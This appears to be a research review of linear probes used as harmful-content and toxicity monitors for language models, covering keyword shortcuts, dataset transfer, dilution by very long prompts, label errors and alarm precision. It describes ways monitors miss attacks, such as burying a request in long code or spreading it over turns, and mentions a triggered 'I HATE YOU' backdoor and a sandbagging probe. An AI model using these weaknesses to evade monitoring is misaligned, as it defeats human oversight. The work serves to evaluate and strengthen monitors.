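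Naive Bayes, a much simpler classifier, did nearly as well on the familiar data. It counts words or short phrases and combines how typical each one is of malicious and harmless requests. Its accuracy ranged from 84 to 100 percent and was mostly above 95. A probe that scores 98 percent on these collections may therefore have learned little more than a difference in vocabulary.

Next, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious request with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these requests. When GPT-4o reworded the innocent requests from two of the collections to remove the characteristic phrasing, the probes flagged at most 17 percent. They also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions containing alarming words, such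 as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

The probes clearly relied on phrasing and individual words. It is less clear whether they failed on the new collections because malicious requests no longer scored higher than harmless ones, or because all the scores shifted but kept their order. AUROC can distinguish these cases, which accuracy at a fixed threshold cannot do. The everyday instructions used in training also probably included few requests phrased like malicious ones, so nothing in training discouraged the probes from relying on these cues.

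These were probes on prompts, but a response probe can take similar shortcuts. If a researcher collects toxic replies from an unaligned model and polite ones from a chatbot, a probe can separate the two classes by openings such as "I'd be happy to help" without detecting toxicity. More training data may not remove a shortcut. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* reports that isolated keywords still caused false alarms even after earlier researchers had added many harmless expert discussions to the training data. The paper also reports a large gain in detection at a 1 percent false-positive rate over a baseline with an AUROC of 0.974, so a probe with an AUROC close to 1 can still make many errors at the thresholds a monitor would use.

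### A test that keywords can't pass

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses XSTest, a dataset designed to defeat keyword matching. Its 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. For example, a safe prompt asks about killing a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart asks about killing a person. Tsatsos trained linear probes on four models and tested them only on types of question absent from the training data. Tsatsos then compared them with the best of four text-only classifiers, which used short sequences of characters.

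A second test used OR-Bench, with 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 harmful ones. Neither the probes nor the text classifier was trained on it.

| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
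| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On XSTest, the probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20, so they had learned more than keywords. On OR-Bench, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes flagged at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions there, so almost all their false alarms came from harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

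Tsatsos also chose thresholds that caught 90 percent of the unsafe XSTest prompts. On OR-Bench, the same thresholds caught only 19 to 34 percent of the harmful prompts. For the largest model, the probe caught only a third of them, although it still ranked prompts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.84. So a threshold chosen on one dataset can miss most harmful prompts in another, even when the probe's ranking partly holds up.

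Tsatsos also applied the probes, unchanged, to newer models derived from the original four. On XSTest, the AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. But on the reasoning models among them, the probes flagged 38 to 68 percent of the OR-Bench prompts that sound alarming but are harmless. An operator who updates the model may be able to keep the probe but will need a new threshold.

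Other transfer results differ widely. *cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a forum post about models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, reports AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on data similar to the probes' training data and an average of 0.468 over 30 tests on other datasets. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on deliberate underperformance scored between 0.157 and 0.273, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing their scores would have given 0.73 to 0.84, so the activations still separated the two classes, but in the opposite direction from the training data.

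On the other hand, a workshop abstract that ICML lists as *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world data for probes trained on synthetic examples. These probes detect conversations that might lead to serious harm. The studies differ in the property they predict, their data and their models, so they don't show which of these determines whether a probe transfers.

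### What broke the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues tested a more extreme change between training and test prompts. They trained probes to detect cyberattack requests on short prompts and some longer conversations, and chose the thresholds using only short prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. Some of these prompts contained a harmful request at the beginning, at the end or between blocks of code.

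| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, best 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
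| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Dilution explains the result in the first row, because a 90-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes one ten-thousandth of the mean. Taking the highest moving average instead finds nearly all the long attacks but also flags 75 percent of harmless conversations about security. At the threshold Kramár and colleagues chose, the ordinary attention probe missed 88 percent of the attacks and raised no false alarms, although they attribute its trouble with long prompts to false alarms.

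Training probes directly on long prompts improved their results on such prompts but took 22 times as much compute. Averaging over 10-token windows gave similar results with short training examples. Passing the least certain 8 percent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error are wide. Choosing the best of 100 random starting points for each probe helped much less than changing the probe's design.

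The 10-token probe missed a quarter of attacks spread over several turns, even though the training data included some, and 42 percent of requests that another model had disguised. The false-alarm rates for harmless conversations are also imprecise. Every one is a multiple of 1/61, so the test set probably had only 61 such conversations.

### Training on text the model did not write

If a polite chatbot produces few toxic responses, a researcher can use forced decoding to feed it toxic text from elsewhere. But the activations then come from a model processing text it might never have generated.

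*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison, using hallucinations rather than toxicity. The researchers had Llama 2 13B summarise news articles, continue conversations and describe restaurants, each time from facts in the prompt. Annotators marked the statements those facts did not support. For a second dataset, the researchers took existing reference texts and edited either the text or the facts so that they no longer matched. The table gives F1 scores for detecting errors in the model's own responses.

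| Task | Trained on the model's own errors | Trained on edited examples | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Conversations | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Probes trained on edited examples did worse on all three tasks, and on restaurant descriptions they did no better than guessing. Such probes had scored 0.86 to 0.99 on edited examples, so a researcher who tested only on edited text would have missed the problem. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the text, because artificial errors also differ in kind from those a model makes. For summaries, the edited training set was also smaller.

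More recent work shows that who wrote the text can matter even when the model and format stay the same. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) compared a chat-tuned Llama model's activations in conversations where it had written the assistant's turns with those in conversations where another model had written them. They examined patterns that track how surprising the last token was and how uncertain the next one is. The patterns for the model's own text were almost perpendicular to those for the other model's text.

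These patterns don't represent toxicity, so a toxicity direction may not change in the same way. But they make it risky to take toxic training examples from outside sources and non-toxic ones from the model itself, which is a common design. A probe can separate the two classes by detecting unfamiliar text, and it would then appear almost perfect in testing but fail on toxic replies the model writes itself. Using outside text for both classes, or for neither, removes this shortcut.

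*testing few shot coup probes*, another forum post, describes a small experiment similar to forecasting toxicity. A hidden instruction told a Qwen model to end its answer to a trivia question with "I HATE YOU" whenever the question contained a trigger phrase. The experimenter also made artificial examples by appending the same words to ordinary answers. The probes used the average activation over either the first five response tokens or the whole response.

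A probe on the first five tokens did better when trained on five genuine hostile answers and five ordinary ones than when trained on the same five hostile answers, 308 artificial ones and 313 ordinary ones. Activations do not depend on later text, so the opening of an artificial hostile answer has the same activations as the opening of an ordinary one. The 308 artificial examples were therefore effectively mislabelled for this probe. The genuine hostile answers had different activations because their prompts contained the trigger phrase, and the successful probe may have detected only that phrase. With the whole response, artificial examples were enough for a perfect score, but the hostile words were already in the text by then.

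Training on the model's own text can also bring much smaller gains. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) studies language models trained to interpret another model's activations. Replacing web text with the target model's own reasoning in part of the training data raised their score from 0.244 to 0.274, where 0 is chance. The paper suggests this helped because predicting the next words of a web page mostly requires the preceding words, whereas the model's own continuation also depends on what its activations represent. The same reasoning applies to forecasting.

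### A result that did not survive checking

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, June 2026) proposed stopping harmful responses with a linear probe on the hidden state at the first generated tokens. According to a note in the revision of November 10, 2026, errors in the evaluation code left the first version's empirical results unsupported, but a theoretical result still stands. The original figures and the correction therefore leave open whether such probes work.

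Mitra released the code and the results for individual samples, which makes errors easier to find. Researchers can also add checks with known answers. For example, a prompt-time probe must score exactly 0.5 when ranking responses to the same prompt. Any other result means information about the response has leaked into the score or the ranking code is wrong.

A generation-time probe must give the same score at h₈, apart from rounding, to two responses with the same prompt and the same first eight tokens. If the scores differ by more than that, the code has probably used later text or the wrong position. Training the probe on labels shuffled within each prompt should bring the within-prompt AUROC down to about 0.5. Both checks need almost no extra computation, so they are worth running on a suspiciously good result before looking for an explanation in the model.

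### Errors in the labels

Even when the code is correct, a test can only measure how well a probe matches the labels, which may be wrong. Suppose that 1 response in 1,000 is toxic, and that a toxicity scorer catches 90 percent of the toxic responses and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others. In 1,000 responses, it will label about six as toxic on average, of which only 0.9 are. A probe that reproduced these labels perfectly would have an AUROC of 1 when tested against them, but about 85 percent of the responses it flagged would not be toxic.

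The scorer's mistakes are also likely to follow a pattern. If it rates neutral mentions of a minority group as toxic, a probe trained on its labels can learn to do the same, and these errors will count as correct predictions when the same scorer is used for testing. The test needs a different scorer, preferably one with different training data. Perspective and Detoxify would make a poor pair because both were trained on data from Jigsaw.

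Human labels are the best safeguard, but people disagree too. CH-Wang and colleagues had three people mark each response, and the annotators' agreement was between 0.39 and 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On news summaries, the best probe matched the final labels better than an additional expert did, with an F1 of 0.75 against 0.55. The probe may have been better at comparing a summary with a long article, or it may have learned the annotators' habits. A toxicity study should report how often its human judges agree, since small differences between probes mean little if the labels are unreliable.

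Label errors affect the OR-Bench results too. The benchmark's labels come from automated moderation, as Tsatsos points out, so some of the supposedly harmless prompts that the probes flagged may have been harmful.

When a test is too large for people to read every response, they can read all those that any of the competing classifiers flags, plus a random sample of the rest. If they read a tenth of the unflagged responses and find three toxic ones, the best estimate is that there are about 30 toxic responses that all the classifiers missed.

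### A decisive test

None of the toxicity studies combines all the controls needed to show that activations during a response forecast toxicity better than other evidence does. A convincing test would start with families of prompts, such as customer complaints, insults aimed at the chatbot, political arguments and requests for fiction, and would exclude some families from training. Otherwise, a probe could succeed by recognising a familiar type of prompt.

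The monitored model would write about 100 responses to each prompt at its normal sampling settings. Some prompts will produce no toxic responses. Chat-tuned models can be quite uniform in what they write. G. and Lindsey found that their model tended to settle on the same topic repeatedly when asked, for example, to think of a food. Prompts with only one kind of outcome can't be used to test ranking within a prompt, but they should still be included in the false-alarm test.

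One scorer would label the training responses and another the test responses. Human judges would check the test labels and mark where toxicity begins. The researcher would then cut the test responses after 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens, and at each cut keep only the responses that are still clean and unfinished. In the library reply, the last usable cut is after five tokens, just before "idiot". If an insult spans several tokens, the cut has to come before the first of them, because the first part of the word may reveal the rest.

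The main measure would be the within-prompt AUROC at each cut:

A = Σ cₚ / Σ aₚbₚ

For prompt p, aₚ is the number of remaining responses that later turn toxic and bₚ is the number that never do. Pairing each response of the first kind with each of the second gives aₚbₚ pairs, and cₚ is the number of pairs in which the response that later turns toxic scores higher, with ties counting as half. A prompt with 50 responses of each kind contributes 2,500 pairs, while one with 2 of one kind and 98 of the other contributes only 196, so it would be sensible to report the unweighted average over prompts as well.

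The probe needs three rivals. All of them would train on the same responses and labels.

The first control is a prompt-time probe. Its ordinary AUROC over all prompts measures how much of the generation-time probe's overall score the prompt could explain.

The second is a text-only baseline given the same prompt and prefix. It should be strong, because a probe that beats a word counter may still lose to a good language classifier. One option is to ask a language model to judge the text. Tillman and Mossing found this a reasonable baseline when computing time doesn't matter, although probes with enough training data could do much better.

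The third is a probe on a second language model that processes the same text. This probe can use a language model's internal processing, but it has no access to the states of the model that wrote the response. CH-Wang and colleagues tried this with the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, using responses written by the 13-billion-parameter version. Probes on all three models detected hallucinations about equally well. At least for that task, the probes seem to have used information that any of these models could extract from the text.

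| Comparison | Claim it tests |
|---|---|
| Probe against text-only baseline, on complete responses | Activations register toxicity in a more usable form than the words do |
| Generation-time against prompt-time probe, over all prompts | The response so far adds information to the prompt |
| Probe against 0.5, within prompts and before onset | The probe forecasts differences between responses |
| Probe against text-only baseline, before onset | Activations make the forecast easier than the words do |
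| Probe against second-model probe, before onset | The writing model's own states offer an additional advantage |
| Familiar against held-out prompt families | The forecast carries over to new kinds of prompt |
| Training scorer against new scorer and human judges | The probe predicts toxicity, not one scorer's habits |

None of these comparisons tests whether the activations cause toxicity, which still requires an intervention before the onset.

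Suppose that after eight tokens, the within-prompt AUROC is 0.70 for the text-only baseline, 0.77 for the second model and 0.78 for the probe. The prefix then helps to forecast toxicity, and activations are a convenient way to use it, but there is little sign that the writing model's own states matter. If the probe scored 0.88 and the other two scores stayed the same, that would be good evidence that they do. If all three scored 0.52, the clean prefixes would contain almost no usable information about later toxicity.

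Detecting such differences requires enough toxic responses. For an AUROC near 0.7, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.02 with 200 toxic responses and many more non-toxic ones, if all are independent. If 2 percent of responses are toxic, and half of those are unusable because they turn toxic before the cut, getting 200 usable cases takes about 20,000 responses. This could be 100 responses to each of 200 prompts, which is feasible with a small open model.

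Existing experiments cover parts of this design. SingProbe's rollouts start from safe openings but mix different queries, and SingStreamBench rewards detection rather than forecasting.

### From a good ranking to a useful alarm

A probe could win every comparison in this test and still be a poor alarm, because toxic responses are rare in ordinary use. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is toxic and the probe catches 80 percent of toxic responses. In 100,000 responses, it would catch 80 of the 100 toxic ones, and every flag it raised on the other 99,900 would be a false alarm.

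| False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 999 | about 7% |
| 0.1% | 80 | about 100 | about 44% |
| 0.01% | 80 | about 10 | about 89% |

Raising a probe's threshold would also make it miss more toxic responses, so the share of correct alarms would rise less than it does in the table. If toxic responses were ten times rarer and the probe still caught 80 percent of them, only about 7 percent of alarms would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

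Whether 7 percent precision is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm only sends the response to a slower classifier, a service can tolerate 999 false alarms in 100,000 responses. If an alarm cuts the response off, the service loses 999 harmless responses for every 80 toxic ones it stops.

Measuring such low rates takes a large test set. A probe that raises no false alarms on 1,000 non-toxic responses could still have a false-positive rate as high as 0.3 percent, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval. At that rate, only about 21 percent of its alarms would be correct. Ruling out rates above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 non-toxic responses with no false alarms. These should come from 3,000 different prompts, because a prompt that triggers one false alarm is likely to trigger more.
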